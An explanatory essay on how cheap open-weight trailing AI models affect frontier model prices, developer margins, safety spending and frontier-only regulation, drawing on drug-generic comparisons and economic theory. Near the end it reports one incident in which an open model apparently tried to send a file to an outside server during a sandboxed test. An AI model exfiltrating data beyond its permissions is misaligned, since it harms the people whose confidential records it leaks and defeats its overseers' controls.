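# How cheap trailing AI models affect frontier prices, safety investment and regulation

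## Frontier models, cheap followers and the comparison with generic drugs

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models available at a given time. In late 2026 the best-known ones come from three American companies: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. A trailing model reaches a given level of capability some months after a frontier model did, usually at a much lower price. This delay is called the capability lag. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba build many of the trailing models. Most of these are open-weight models, meaning that their developers have published the trained parameters, the billions of numbers that determine how a model responds. Anyone with the hardware can then run the model, alter it or host it for others.

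Companies were already moving from premium models to cheaper Chinese ones before Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Axios warned that American flagship models could become expensive niche products. The shift could also affect safety and regulation, because frontier developers pay for safety work out of the same budget as everything else, and some laws on advanced AI bind only the largest developers or models. Several commentators have likened the situation to the arrival of generic drugs. Judging that comparison requires some background on how companies sell models, what the models cost to make and run, and how American law treats copies of medicines.

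### How companies sell a model

Individuals mostly pay a flat subscription. Businesses that build a model into their own software usually pay by the token, either to the developer or to a cloud company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft that resells access. A token is a fragment of text, which can be a word, part of a word, a number or a punctuation mark. Anthropic's *Pricing* puts it at roughly three quarters of an English word. The token price is the charge per million tokens, and it is higher for output (the text the model writes) than for input (the text it reads).

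Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the company's most capable generally available model at $8/$40 (input/output). DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* lists V4 Pro at $1.32/$3.96 during peak hours and half that at other times. Anthropic's price is therefore about six times DeepSeek's for input and ten times for output at peak, and about twelve and twenty times off-peak. DeepSeek's peak hours follow the Chinese working day, so an office in New York or San Francisco pays the off-peak rate from nine to five.

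Anthropic gives the example of an hour-long coding session in which the model reads 50,000 tokens and writes 15,000. Those tokens cost $1.00 at Fable 5.2's rates, compared with about 13 cents at peak and 6 cents off-peak at V4 Pro's.

That gap is real, but it is a rough measure. The two models are not equally capable, so part of the difference pays for better work. High-end models also tend to use many more tokens on the same task, as Tech Brew's *Maybe you don’t need the brand name AI* points out, so the gap per finished task is wider than the gap per token. Discounts also mean that few large customers pay the list price on everything. Anthropic halves its rates for batch jobs that can wait, negotiates volume discounts case by case, and charges only $0.20 per million tokens when Fable 5.2 rereads text that it has recently processed.

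### Fixed and marginal cost

Training a model is a fixed cost, which the developer pays once no matter how many answers it later sells. The marginal cost is the cost of running the model to produce one more answer, which is cents or less for a typical request. A developer has to charge more than the marginal cost to recover what it spent on training.

Accounts for 2025 give an idea of the proportions. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, worked from press reports of Anthropic's near-final projections for that year. On $4.5 billion of revenue Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training, and its reported gross margin of 40% implies about $2.7 billion for running the models. Serving customers therefore left $1.8 billion over, less than half of what training cost. (Investors covered the rest.)

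Thin surpluses like this are very sensitive to price. If Anthropic had cut every price by 10% that year and sold the same number of tokens, revenue would have dropped to $4.05 billion while the cost of serving stayed at $2.7 billion. The surplus available for training, research, staff and safety work would have shrunk by a quarter, from $1.8 billion to $1.35 billion. Lower prices also increase usage, which offsets some of the loss, but each extra token costs money to serve.

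The "fixed cost" picture needs two qualifications. Training is a fixed cost only for a given model, and a developer that wants to stay at the frontier pays again, usually more, for the next one. Marginal cost also varies, because an additional answer costs more than the average one when demand exceeds the capacity a developer has reserved. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.286 billion, against $8.945 billion for compute and infrastructure, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). In the third quarter, its operating expenses reached $17.5 billion and overtook its revenue of $17 billion, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Part of the increase was a $2 billion non-cash charge for a donation programme, but the company mainly blamed computing power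 bought on short-term contracts, which costs it significantly more than capacity under its long-term deals.

### What open weights change

The developer of a closed model decides who may sell access to it and on what terms. A developer that publishes the weights gives up much of that control. Alderson's *Open weights are quietly closing up* lists three benefits for buyers. They can keep sensitive data on their own machines. They can retrain the model on their own material or compress it to fit their hardware. They can also save money, because dozens of companies will host an open-weight model, generally at less than a tenth of the frontier price per token.

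Hosting is cheap because the host never paid for training. It downloads the files, rents or buys the chips, and needs to cover only the cost of running the model plus some profit. If it charges much more than that, a rival with the same files can undercut it, and customers who switch get the same model, though perhaps with slower or less reliable service. Marketplaces make switching almost effortless. OpenRouter, the best known, can automatically send a customer's request to the cheapest host. According to textbook economics, the price in such a market should fall towards the running cost, and the model's developer can do little to stop it.

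Independent hosts sometimes sell a model for less than its developer does. DeepSeek sells its smaller V4 Flash for $0.22/$0.66 off-peak. Doubleword, an independent host, sells the same release for $0.09/$0.18, and for about half of that if the customer can wait a day. Its immediate service has limited capacity, so it cannot meet unlimited demand at the lowest prices.

Kimi K3 is a less clear case. When Moonshot published the weights in late July, seven hosts offered the model on OpenRouter, and Willison (2026) observed in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that most charged the same $3/$15 as Moonshot. OpenRouter's *Kimi K3* listing later showed 19 hosts. The lowest output price was $9.50, and the host with the most traffic charged $9.60. But ten of the 28 offers were still exactly $3/$15, and a few were more expensive.

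The licence may explain some of this. Any hosting business whose group revenue exceeds $20 million over twelve months must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially, so Moonshot can ask for a share of the proceeds. K3's size probably matters too, because it has 2.8 trillion parameters, about ten times as many as V4 Flash, and competition cannot push the price below the cost of running the model. Open-weight models can still carry restrictions on who may sell them, and Moonshot itself avoids the term "open source".

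The supply of such models is not guaranteed either. Alderson reported in May 2026 that licences were tightening overall, though DeepSeek was an exception. Alibaba was releasing some models first, or only, through its own paid service, and Meta had not released the weights of its newest models.

### The bargain behind generic drugs

Medicines have a similar cost structure. A company spends heavily to find a compound and prove in clinical trials that it is safe and effective, but each pill then costs little to make. The company sells the medicine under its own name as a brand drug. A generic is a copy with the same active ingredient. Other manufacturers can sell generics after loss of exclusivity, the date when patents and other legal protections stop blocking copies.

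The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) once had no legal route for approving generic copies of drugs first approved after 1962, even when the patents had expired. A company that wanted to sell a copy had to run its own full clinical studies, although the originator had already done them. A speaker at a Brookings event (2024) said these studies cost so much that the policy in effect extended patents indefinitely.

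Congress changed this in 1984 with the Drug Price Competition and Patent Term Restoration Act, usually called the Hatch-Waxman Act. The Act was a compromise between brand-name and generic drug makers.

Generic drug makers got a short approval route, the abbreviated new drug application (FDA, *Hatch-Waxman Letters*). The applicant shows that its product is equivalent to the brand drug instead of repeating the trials, so it relies on evidence that the brand company produced and paid for. *The Hatch-Waxman Act*, a Congressional Research Service review, states that generic drugs would not exist without the brand companies' research and testing.

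According to the *Summary of Federal Laws*, the Act gave originators five years of market exclusivity for drugs with a new active compound, regardless of patent status, and three years for other changes that needed new clinical studies, such as a new dosing schedule. It also let them recover part of the patent term they had lost while waiting for approval.

Brand companies use a public register, the "Orange Book", to list the patents that cover each drug. According to the Congressional Research Service's short guide to the Act, a generic company must deal with every listed patent. Typically it either waits for the patent to expire or asserts that the patent is invalid or does not cover its product, which risks an infringement lawsuit. To encourage such challenges, the Act offers 180 days of exclusivity to certain generic applicants, generally the first to challenge.

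Drug law first delays generic copies for a period and then helps them enter the market. No statute does either for AI. A frontier developer's head start lasts as long as its rivals take to catch up. Those rivals build a different model that performs similarly, whereas a generic maker reproduces the same molecule.

### Who applied the comparison to AI

In *Would You Buy Generic AI?* (March 2026), the venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz compared cheap AI models to generic drugs. His example was ibuprofen, which Costco sells under its own label for 80% less than the branded Advil. He argued that DeepSeek's V3 similarly matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on most benchmarks for 90% less. He wrote that drug companies get twenty years of patent protection before generics arrive, while an AI developer gets weeks.

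Part of his explanation was distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs so that it acquires some of the other's abilities. Anthropic had accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of distilling Claude on an industrial scale. He also pointed to subsidies from Chinese cloud companies and to DeepSeek's low training costs.

Tunguz's source does not support the claim of equal capability. He cites DeepSeek's technical report on V3, from December 2024, which cannot contain the comparison because GPT-5.2 came out about a year later. His prices are more reliable, but the 90% discount is an extreme case. In July he compared GPT-5.2 with a range of leading open-weight models, on a mix of nine input tokens to one output token, and found that the median model was only about 15% cheaper. The 90% discount applied to the cheapest, DeepSeek's V4 Flash. Even for a single model, the discount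 depended on the seller. In his March figures, the price of V3 ranged from $0.14 per million input tokens at DeepSeek to $1.25 at the American host Together AI.

Alderson's version, from May, is more modest and in some ways more useful. He argued that a credible alternative restrains prices even if most customers never switch, because a frontier developer that raised its prices fivefold overnight would lose a huge number of customers. He did not say that open-weight models equal the frontier. He borrowed the argument from the theory of contestable markets, which holds that the threat of entry can restrain a monopolist, and he admitted that the fit is loose because the theory assumes entrants have almost no sunk costs. He said drug companies respond to generics by cutting prices towards the generic level and concentrating on new treatments to stay ahead, and he expected AI developers to do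 much the same.

Buyers may not behave as either version suggests. MIT Sloan used a supermarket version of the comparison to introduce research co-authored by Frank Nagle. Shoppers usually buy the generic when it is nearly as good, but the research found that closed models took nearly 80% of the tokens on OpenRouter, although they cost users six times as much on average.

### Revenue, safety and the reach of the law

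A frontier developer's revenue depends on how much it can charge and for how long. Its premium window is the period after release when its model has no close cheap substitute. After that it faces a price ceiling, the most it can charge a buyer before the trailing model becomes the better deal. Price erosion, the fall in price after cheaper substitutes arrive, could be steep or slight. This depends largely on segmentation, the split between buyers who switch for a lower price and those who stay with the premium product. If the second group is large and spends heavily, a developer might lose many customers but little income.

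Changes in revenue may affect safety investment, meaning the money, staff and computing power a developer devotes to making a model safer, and the time it delays release to do so. A company with squeezed margins might cut this investment. It might also maintain it if customers, insurers or governments insist, or if the safety budget depends more on investor funding than on customer revenue. The size of a price fall is therefore not enough to predict how safety investment will change.

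Cheaper followers would pose a legal problem even if frontier developers kept every customer. A frontier-only rule is a legal duty that applies only above a threshold of training compute, capability or developer revenue. It covers the first company to reach a dangerous capability. Months later, a smaller developer may release a cheaper model with the same capability and weights that anyone can download. Whether the duty applies to that model depends on how the legislature defined the threshold.

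## The view that cheap followers will hold frontier prices down

If a trailing model can match today's frontier in six months for a small fraction of the original training cost, a frontier developer can charge a premium for about six months. After that, it can charge extra only for what its newer models do and the cheap ones still can't. The philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib make the most detailed case for this in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (2026), which responds to antitrust scholars who fear that AI is a natural monopoly. A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two. Railways were a classic case, because once one company had laid track, a second line was mostly waste. Frontier AI looks similar, since training a model is expensive but each answer is cheap.

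The same scholars worried that a leader with more customers would collect more user data, build better models and so attract still more customers. Goldstein and Salib reply that developers now improve models mainly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and training strengthens whatever produced the correct ones. This depends more on good practice problems than on a large customer base, so a follower with few users can still catch up.

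### The arithmetic of following

Their argument about training costs rests on two observations. Capability rises slowly with computing power, so a developer with much less computing power ends up only somewhat behind. Training methods also keep improving, so reaching any given level of capability takes less and less computing power.

The evidence for slow returns comes from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020). *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* reports that loss, a score for how badly a model predicts the next token, is proportional to training compute raised to the power −0.050. A developer with half the compute therefore gets a loss about 3.5% higher (2^0.05 = 1.035), and one with a tenth of the compute gets a loss about 12% higher. Halving the loss would take about a million times as much compute (2^20).

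Goldstein and Salib rely on *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues, for evidence that training costs fall. The paper estimates that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. On that trend, if a frontier training run costs $1 billion, a rival could get the same result for $595 million six months later, $354 million after a year and $125 million after two.

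Now suppose the rival waits six months and spends $100 million, a tenth of what the frontier run cost. Better methods give it 1.7 times as much effective compute per dollar, so it has about a sixth of the frontier run's effective compute. Under the power law, its loss would be fairly close to the frontier model's, about 9% higher.

Goldstein and Salib's real example compares GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, with DeepSeek's V3, a clearly better model. GPT-4 cost OpenAI over $100 million to train, while DeepSeek reported training V3 for just over $5 million. Goldstein and Salib say the models were a year apart, but the gap was about 21 months (March 2023 to December 2024). Halving every eight months, a $100 million training cost would have fallen to about $16 million in that time, so DeepSeek's cost was well below the trend if the two figures are comparable.

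They add that training costs are modest next to the size of the market, which leaves room for several firms. They use a speculative figure of $1 billion for training GPT-5, put the cost of serving ChatGPT's users at perhaps $5 billion a year, and cite expected 2025 revenue of more than $13 billion for OpenAI.

### How cheap is it really?

If the cost of matching a frontier model halves every eight months, a follower six months behind still pays about 60% of the original cost. For followers to be cheap, either the cost has to fall faster or buyers have to accept a somewhat worse model.

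Newer estimates show a faster fall in the compute needed for a given capability. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho's best guess is about tenfold a year, with an 80% range of twofold to fiftyfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looked specifically at catching up, using the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached each capability level with the least compute. It found a fall of 16-fold or 60-fold a year, depending on the averaging method. The table applies these rates to a $1 billion training run, assuming that cost falls in line with compute.

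| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Cost of matching after six months | After a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 2.8× | $595 million | $354 million |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10× | $316 million | $100 million |
| Epoch AI, 80% range | 2× to 50× | $707 million to $141 million | $500 million to $20 million |
| MIRI | 16× to 60× | $250 million to $129 million | $63 million to $17 million |

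All of these rest on thin data. Ho jokes that his own figure might depend on what he had for breakfast.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of the efficiency gains it estimates to two changes that save more compute at larger scale: the move to the transformer architecture, and a better balance between model size and training data. A small developer would therefore benefit much less from that progress than a large one. This is probably a minor obstacle for a company that trains models as large as Moonshot's Kimi K3, and the finding is extrapolated across five orders of magnitude from small experiments. Distillation helps followers more directly. Epoch AI gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training compute.

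The cost of experiments is a bigger problem for the argument. DeepSeek's $5 million covers V3's training but not the research that led to it. Goldstein and Salib answer that OpenAI's figure leaves out research too, and that anyone can now reproduce V3 for about $5 million. But V3 is already free to download, and a company that wants to match the next frontier model has to run experiments to find out what works. Epoch AI found that final training runs were a small share of research and development compute at the Chinese followers MiniMax and Z.ai, just as at OpenAI. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* concludes that copying doesn't spare followers the cost of experiments. Following is probably still cheaper than leading, but comparing only final training runs exaggerates the difference.

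The power law is the weaker half of the case. A 9% gap in loss is weak evidence of whether a model can finish a day-long programming task. The law also describes pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and Goldstein and Salib say that pretraining is no longer the main source of progress. Their six-month figure has better support than their explanation of it. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the top open-weight model six to seven months behind the frontier in cyber capabilities in October 2026.

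### Easy switching and expensive chips

Cheap followers restrain frontier prices only if customers can switch to them. In *Three theses on AI value capture* (May 2026), Garicano and Saa-Requejo argue that customers can switch, and that frontier developers will therefore keep little of the value they create.

Their first thesis is that competition among model sellers will stay intense. A business that sends text to a model and gets text back can switch provider by changing a setting, and it keeps the data it used to customise the model. Facebook users, by contrast, can't easily leave because their friends are there. When they wrote, MiniMax M2.5, which they call the most used Chinese model, cost $1.15 per million output tokens, against $25 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. If the frontier developers tacitly agreed to raise prices, many customers could move to less capable open-weight models,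 which limits how much the frontier developers can charge.

The prices they quote also show that the limit cheap followers place on frontier prices can be high. Anthropic was charging about 22 times as much as MiniMax and still had plenty of customers.

The second thesis concerns frontier developers' dependence on a few chip suppliers, above all Nvidia, the memory makers and TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer. AI chips took 9% of the output of TSMC's N3 production process in 2025, and projections cited by Garicano and Saa-Requejo put that share at 60% in 2026 and 90% in 2027. Developers thus buy from powerful suppliers and sell to customers who can easily switch. Garicano and Saa-Requejo don't discuss how a chip shortage affects trailing models. Their hosts need chips too, so a shortage makes these models more expensive to run and raises the ceiling they put on frontier prices.

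Their third thesis is that a lack of intelligence rarely holds organisations back. A tax authority can already use AI to flag suspicious returns, but officials must justify each adverse decision in law and defend it on appeal, and a smarter model doesn't remove that work. Garicano and Saa-Requejo conclude that replacing a six-month-old model with the newest one usually adds little. This thesis matters most for prices, because easy switching doesn't threaten a seller whose product does a much better job. They accept that AI is remarkable at coding but reply that coding is a small part of the economy. A frontier developer's revenue, though, depends on coding's share of spending on AI, which is surely much larger.

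They expect the developers to struggle even when individual models make money, because each developer has to put its income into the next training run. They cite Epoch AI's estimate that the cost of training a frontier model has grown 2.4 times a year since 2016. Their example is EMI, the British company that invented the CT scanner in the early 1970s. Its chief engineer won a Nobel Prize in 1979, but by 1980 the company needed rescuing because it had put all its revenue from the scanner into staying ahead. The example illustrates the financial strain of a technology race, but it is weaker evidence about prices, since a company can charge high prices and still have to spend all its revenue on staying ahead.

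Garicano and Saa-Requejo concede that frontier developers can make a profit. On the day they published, Anthropic told investors to expect second-quarter revenue of $10.9 billion, up from $4.8 billion in the first quarter, and its first operating profit, of around $559 million, or about 5% of revenue. They noted that the company reportedly expected to return to losses later in the year. The third-quarter operating loss, which Anthropic blamed mainly on short-term computing contracts, fits the thesis about suppliers better than the one about customers.

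Garicano and Saa-Requejo think the frontier could still pull away from its followers if more use made models better and better models attracted more use, as happened when Google pulled ahead of Microsoft in search. They think this might happen in coding, with models that improve themselves as the extreme case, even though most corporate contracts stop AI developers from learning from customers' data. Partly as insurance against such outcomes, they want a coalition of middle powers to fund a shared open model.

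### Contestable markets and sunk costs

Alderson's argument that a credible alternative restrains prices even if nobody switches comes from Baumol's *Contestable Markets* (1982). A market is contestable if entry is free, meaning that a newcomer has no disadvantage in technique or perceived quality, and exit is costless, meaning that it can recover whatever it spent to get in. Such a market is open to hit-and-run entry, in which a newcomer slightly undercuts an incumbent that earns more than a normal profit, takes the profit and leaves before prices adjust. Even a lone seller therefore earns no more than a normal return, and with two or more sellers the price falls to marginal cost. Baumol meant this as a benchmark and said that real markets rarely if ever meet it.

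Training costs don't fit the theory well because they are sunk. An airline can resell an aircraft if a route fails, but a developer can't recover what it spent training a model that nobody wants. Stiglitz (1987), in *Technological Change, Sunk Costs, and Competition*, showed that even a small sunk cost can protect an incumbent completely. Suppose the incumbent charges $3 for a task that costs $1 to run, and a rival must spend $10 million on training before it can sell anything. The rival expects its entry to start a price war that drives the price to $1, which would only cover the cost of running the task. It would never recover the $10 million, so it stays out and the incumbent keeps charging $3. The result would be the same if training cost $10,000. Stiglitz concluded that the theory suits innovative industries particularly badly, because most spending on research is sunk.

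DeepSeek and Moonshot entered the market even though this reasoning implies they should have stayed out, so they must expect something the simple model leaves out, such as subsidies, income from their own paid services or customers who value a different product. The market for hosting open-weight models, where hosts pay nothing for training, comes fairly close to Baumol's description.

Contestability can therefore explain why an open-weight model is cheap after release, but not why anyone will train the next one. If Chinese developers stopped publishing weights, the existing models would stay cheap but fall further behind the frontier. Goldstein and Salib describe a version of this problem, in which two ping-pong ball factories compete down to marginal cost and never recoup the cost of their buildings. They don't explain who would keep paying to train open-weight models.

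### Working out the price ceiling

How much more a buyer should pay for the better model depends on what mistakes cost. Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, judge a model by adding its price to the expected cost of its errors. (They also count delay, which the version here leaves out.)

cost per task = price + failure rate × cost of a failure

The price ceiling is the frontier price at which this total is the same for both models:

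price ceiling = trailing price + (frontier success rate − trailing success rate) × cost of a failure

In an illustrative case, a trailing model costs $0.50 a task and succeeds 80% of the time, while a frontier model succeeds 95% of the time. A buyer who loses $4 from each failure would pay at most $0.50 + 0.15 × $4 = $1.10 a task for the frontier model. A buyer who loses $100 from each failure would pay up to $0.50 + 0.15 × $100 = $15.50, about 14 times as much for the same model.

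Some failures cost almost nothing because the buyer can spot them at once and try again. *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) divides the price of an attempt by the success rate to get the expected cost of one correct answer. The trailing model's expected cost is $0.50 / 0.80, or about 63 cents. The frontier model has the same expected cost at 59 cents an attempt, so its premium is only 9 cents an attempt. This assumes that checking is free and that attempts succeed or fail independently. If the trailing model fails on the same hard tasks every time, retrying doesn't help, and the buyer needs the frontier model or a human expert.

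The next table adds a trailing model that has improved to 90%, at the same price.

| Cost of a failure | Ceiling if the trailing model succeeds 80% of the time | Ceiling if it succeeds 90% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Free checks and retries | $0.59 | $0.53 |
| $4 | $1.10 | $0.70 |
| $100 | $15.50 | $5.50 |

As trailing models catch up, the most that any buyer will pay for a frontier model falls, but a buyer whose failures are expensive will still pay 11 times the trailing price. Zellinger and Thomson suggest that an error might cost about $1 in an online shop's search engine and more than $100 in medical notes. They conclude that businesses automating meaningful work should usually buy the most powerful model, because mistakes are likely to cost far more than tokens. This weakens the view that followers will hold prices down, unless the gap in success rates on ordinary work is very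 small, as Garicano and Saa-Requejo's third thesis implies.

In coding, a small time saving can justify paying more for a frontier model. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) cites one developer's estimate that an hour of coding help costs around $10 with a top American model and under 50 cents with DeepSeek. For a programmer who costs $60 an hour, the American model is worth the extra cost if it saves ten minutes more than DeepSeek over that hour.

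### Why some market power may help

Goldstein and Salib want frontier companies to keep some profit. They draw on the work of the 2025 Nobel economics laureates Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, which they read as showing that innovation peaks at a middle level of competition, where rivals push firms to improve but improving is still profitable. Goldstein and Salib think AI may already be near that level. Roughly four companies compete at the frontier, and each advance may earn high profits for a while before followers compete those profits away, so the leaders have to innovate again. They therefore oppose utility-style regulation of AI prices, and suggest that even if AI did become a natural monopoly, the best response might be to do nothing for now.

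They compare this premium window with a patent, which also rewards an inventor with a temporary monopoly. But no law fixes the window's length, and if followers caught up in only two months, the reward might be too small to pay for the next model.

One of Goldstein and Salib's own scenarios raises this problem. They imagine four AI companies in 2045, each with $10 trillion in annual revenue but a profit of only about 1%, or $100 billion, because competition has pushed prices almost down to the cost of running the models. If a training run costs $1 billion and that cost rises 2.4-fold each year, it passes $100 billion in a little over five years. Goldstein and Salib offer the scenario as one possibility among many and say that investors in it would earn poor returns, but they don't say why those investors would keep paying for frontier research.

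### What should happen if the view is right

The argument leads to several expectations about prices and profits:

- The price of a given level of capability should fall within months of a trailing model reaching it. A steady price for each new flagship wouldn't refute this, because the flagship keeps getting better. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* makes the same distinction: the frontier's small lead makes it hard to keep an advantage at a fixed level of capability, so companies have to keep improving their models or offer better services around them.
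- Cuts should be deepest where open-weight substitutes are closest, which probably means small and mid-range models.
- Gross margins should narrow, even if revenue grows quickly.
- Premiums should shrink faster if frontier progress slows. The blogger thomaaaskirk, in *Unit economics vs. the singularity*, argues that distilled models would then close the gap and push prices towards the cost of computing, leaving Anthropic with a profit margin closer to Walmart's 3% than Microsoft's 43%.
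- Developers that sell little besides access to a model should suffer most. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* finds that the pressure falls mainly on the model itself, and less on the distribution, data and customer relationships around it.

The clearest evidence against this view would be a frontier developer keeping its price for a given capability long after followers had matched that capability, without losing customers or margin.

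A price cut alone is weak evidence that cheap followers hold frontier prices down. Goldstein and Salib note that OpenAI's input price fell during 2025 from $10 per million tokens for o3 to $1.25 for the more capable GPT-5. Competition from Anthropic and Google or cheaper computing could have caused that drop. Liu (2026), in *China's AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices*, attributes to Chinese competition both OpenAI's 80% price cut for GPT-5.6 Luna and Anthropic's decision to drop a planned price rise for Sonnet 5. That explanation is more convincing if the decisions came soon after the release of a comparable open-weight model and reduced the developers' margins, and less convincing if the models had simply become cheaper to run.

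## The view that the frontier keeps its premium

Frontier developers could lose most of the market to cheap models and still keep their premium if the buyers who need the best model spend enough on it. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, argues for roughly this outcome in Interconnects' *Open and closed models are on different exponentials* (June 2026). His main example is the coding agent, a program that uses a model to write, run and correct code over long tasks with little supervision. He calls it the first area where a huge market will keep paying much more for better intelligence.

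### Paying for the best agent

Lambert argues that people who rely on an agent for their work will buy the best one instead of settling for good enough, because agents obviously raise their users' output. He says he would pay $2,000 a month himself. For a programmer who costs $60 an hour, $2,000 covers about 33 hours of work, so the agent would have to save about a day a week more than a nearly free one to justify its price. Some programmers surely save that much time, but Lambert also suspects that many companies are forcing agents on staff who get very little out of them.

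He is less optimistic about the API business, in which other companies pay by the token to use a model in their software. He expects frontier developers' API business to decline as they release their best models there later or keep them for their own products. They would do this because computing power is scarce and more profitable to use elsewhere, and because rivals can train their own models on a model's answers, a practice called distillation.

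API customers can also become competitors. Three years ago the code editor Cursor ran entirely on OpenAI's API. It now has its own coding model, Composer 2, built on an open-weight base. *The API War*, by the investors Barabander and Fox, reports that Composer 2 beats Claude Opus 4.6 on key benchmarks at a tenth of the price.

The move away from selling models through the API is mostly a forecast, and Anthropic still sells Fable 5.2 by the token. Lambert expects his predictions to take five to ten years to come true, and thinks that until then the computing shortage and investors' subsidies will affect prices more.

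Lambert also concedes much of the mass market to open-weight models. A business with a narrow, repetitive task will pick one that does it well enough and keep it, because setting it up is expensive. He expects the open-model economy to be worth far more than OpenAI and Anthropic combined, but with that value spread across many companies selling at commodity prices. He therefore largely agrees with Goldstein and Salib about ordinary work.

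Alderson disputes the coding example. In August 2026 he wrote that open-weight models had come close enough to the frontier that most work by agents didn't need a frontier model. He cited a *Financial Times* report of poor uptake of Fable 5, which then cost $10/$50. The poor uptake counts against Lambert's view, though some customers who passed over Fable 5 may have chosen Anthropic's own cheaper models.

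### A luxury tier and a mass market

Satoshi Matsuoka, a supercomputing researcher at the Japanese institute RIKEN, quantifies a similar split in *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030* (2026). Matsuoka compares the future market to the car market. In this forecast, frontier models become a luxury tier for the minority who need them, such as scientists, regulated businesses and users of long-running agents, while open models serve everyone else.

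He assumes that a frontier training run costs $1.5 billion in 2026 and that developers use 2.5 times as much computation each year. Computation gets 25% cheaper a year if memory prices return to normal from 2028, but only 10% cheaper if the current shortage lasts until 2030. In the first case, a training run in 2030 costs $1.5 billion × (2.5 × 0.75)⁴, or about $18.5 billion.

Followers start from an open-weight model and improve it with reinforcement learning and distillation. Matsuoka assumes that matching the previous frontier this way costs $40 million in 2026 and 40% less each year. His rates give these figures:

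| | 2026 | 2028 | 2030 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier run, memory prices normalise | $1.5 billion | $5.3 billion | $18.5 billion |
| Frontier run, shortage continues | $1.5 billion | $7.6 billion | $38.4 billion |
| Matching the previous frontier | $40 million | $14.4 million | $5.2 million |

The cost gap grows from about 40-fold to between 3,600-fold and 7,400-fold by 2030. Even if the followers' cost stayed at $40 million, the gap that year would be at least 460-fold. The assumption that someone will keep publishing strong new models for followers to start from is less certain, and without those models followers would have to pay for pretraining themselves.

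The view that the frontier keeps its premium and the opposite view both start from the fact that following the frontier is cheap, so a wide cost gap doesn't establish that the premium lasts. The premium depends on what Matsuoka calls sticky pricing, in which frontier prices stay the same in dollars while mass-market prices fall. Under the alternative, coupled pricing, businesses send more and more requests to the cheapest adequate model, and the frontier price falls in step with the mass-market price. He models the frontier price in this case as always seven times the mass-market price.

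The difference between sticky and coupled pricing could determine who goes bankrupt. Matsuoka calculates the share of its tokens that a data centre must sell at premium prices to break even, and considers it plausible to sell 10–20% at those prices. For hardware bought in 2028 or 2029 during a continuing memory shortage, the required share is 10–17% under sticky pricing and 21–38% under coupled pricing.

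So far Matsuoka sees more evidence of stickiness than of coupling. In late May 2026 Anthropic took about 42% of the revenue on OpenRouter with about 11% of the tokens, so it earned nearly six times as much per token as everyone else there combined. This is striking because OpenRouter's customers can switch models so easily. But the figures leave out subscriptions and direct contracts, and they describe one moment. Matsuoka's warning sign for coupling is a cut of more than 30% in flagship prices.

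At the 40% gross margin that Anthropic reportedly earned in 2025, a luxury tier would need about $46 billion in annual revenue to pay for an $18.5 billion training run every year. Anthropic's total revenue is already above that level, at $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $68 billion a year. But the final training run is only a small part of research computing, so the full bill would be several times larger and the luxury tier would have to keep growing.

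Matsuoka isn't confident that the frontier will keep its premium. He gives an 18% probability to a future dominated by sticky premium prices, 20% to one in which demand grows so fast that frontier developers keep a durable premium anyway, and 25% to a crash caused by weak demand, coupled pricing or both. These are personal judgements, which he revised over five rounds.

### More than a model

Part of the premium may have little to do with the model. Frontier developers sell the model together with servers, support, a contract, and software that gives the model tools and manages its work. Lambert thinks designing these parts together brings large gains. An open-weight model, by contrast, has to work in many set-ups run by different companies. Matsuoka adds legal compliance and reliability on long tasks, which he thinks benchmarks understate.

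Experience with one developer's model can also make it more expensive for a customer to switch to a rival's. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyses a company that builds a product on one developer's model and later gets the option of using a rival's. While running the product, the company's staff learn how the first model fails and which instructions and tests suit it. Suppose adapting the product to that developer's next model would cost $200,000 and adapting it to the rival's would cost $500,000. The company would then gain from switching only if the rival's model saved it more than $300,000 in other costs.

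This is a good reply to Garicano and Saa-Requejo, who say that a business can switch by changing a setting. The business still has to find out whether its product works afterwards. How large this effect is remains an open question. Xu and colleagues assume the lock-in and derive its consequences. In an extension of their model, staff can apply their existing experience to the rival's model, which makes it harder for the first developer to keep the customer.

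Tunguz expects large companies to concentrate their contracts on one or two vendors and to keep using the first model that does a valuable job well. That helps whichever developer wins the job, whether or not it is at the frontier.

Followers can also build bundles. Cursor has built one around an open-weight model. According to the Qwen team's model card, Alibaba's paid version of Qwen3.8-Max offers image input, longer prompts and built-in tools that the published weights lack. In *This is why we can't have nice things*, the blogger benn considers whether loyalty to applications such as Claude Code could protect frontier developers, but compares the developers to expensive film studios that always need another hit.

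Trust is harder to copy. In October 2026 the AI company Cohere said that an open Alibaba model had tried to send a file to a server in Beijing during a sandboxed test (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*). One incident, reported by a competitor, doesn't establish a pattern. But a bank with confidential records may pay a lot to avoid even a small risk of leaking them.

### Who will keep publishing weights?

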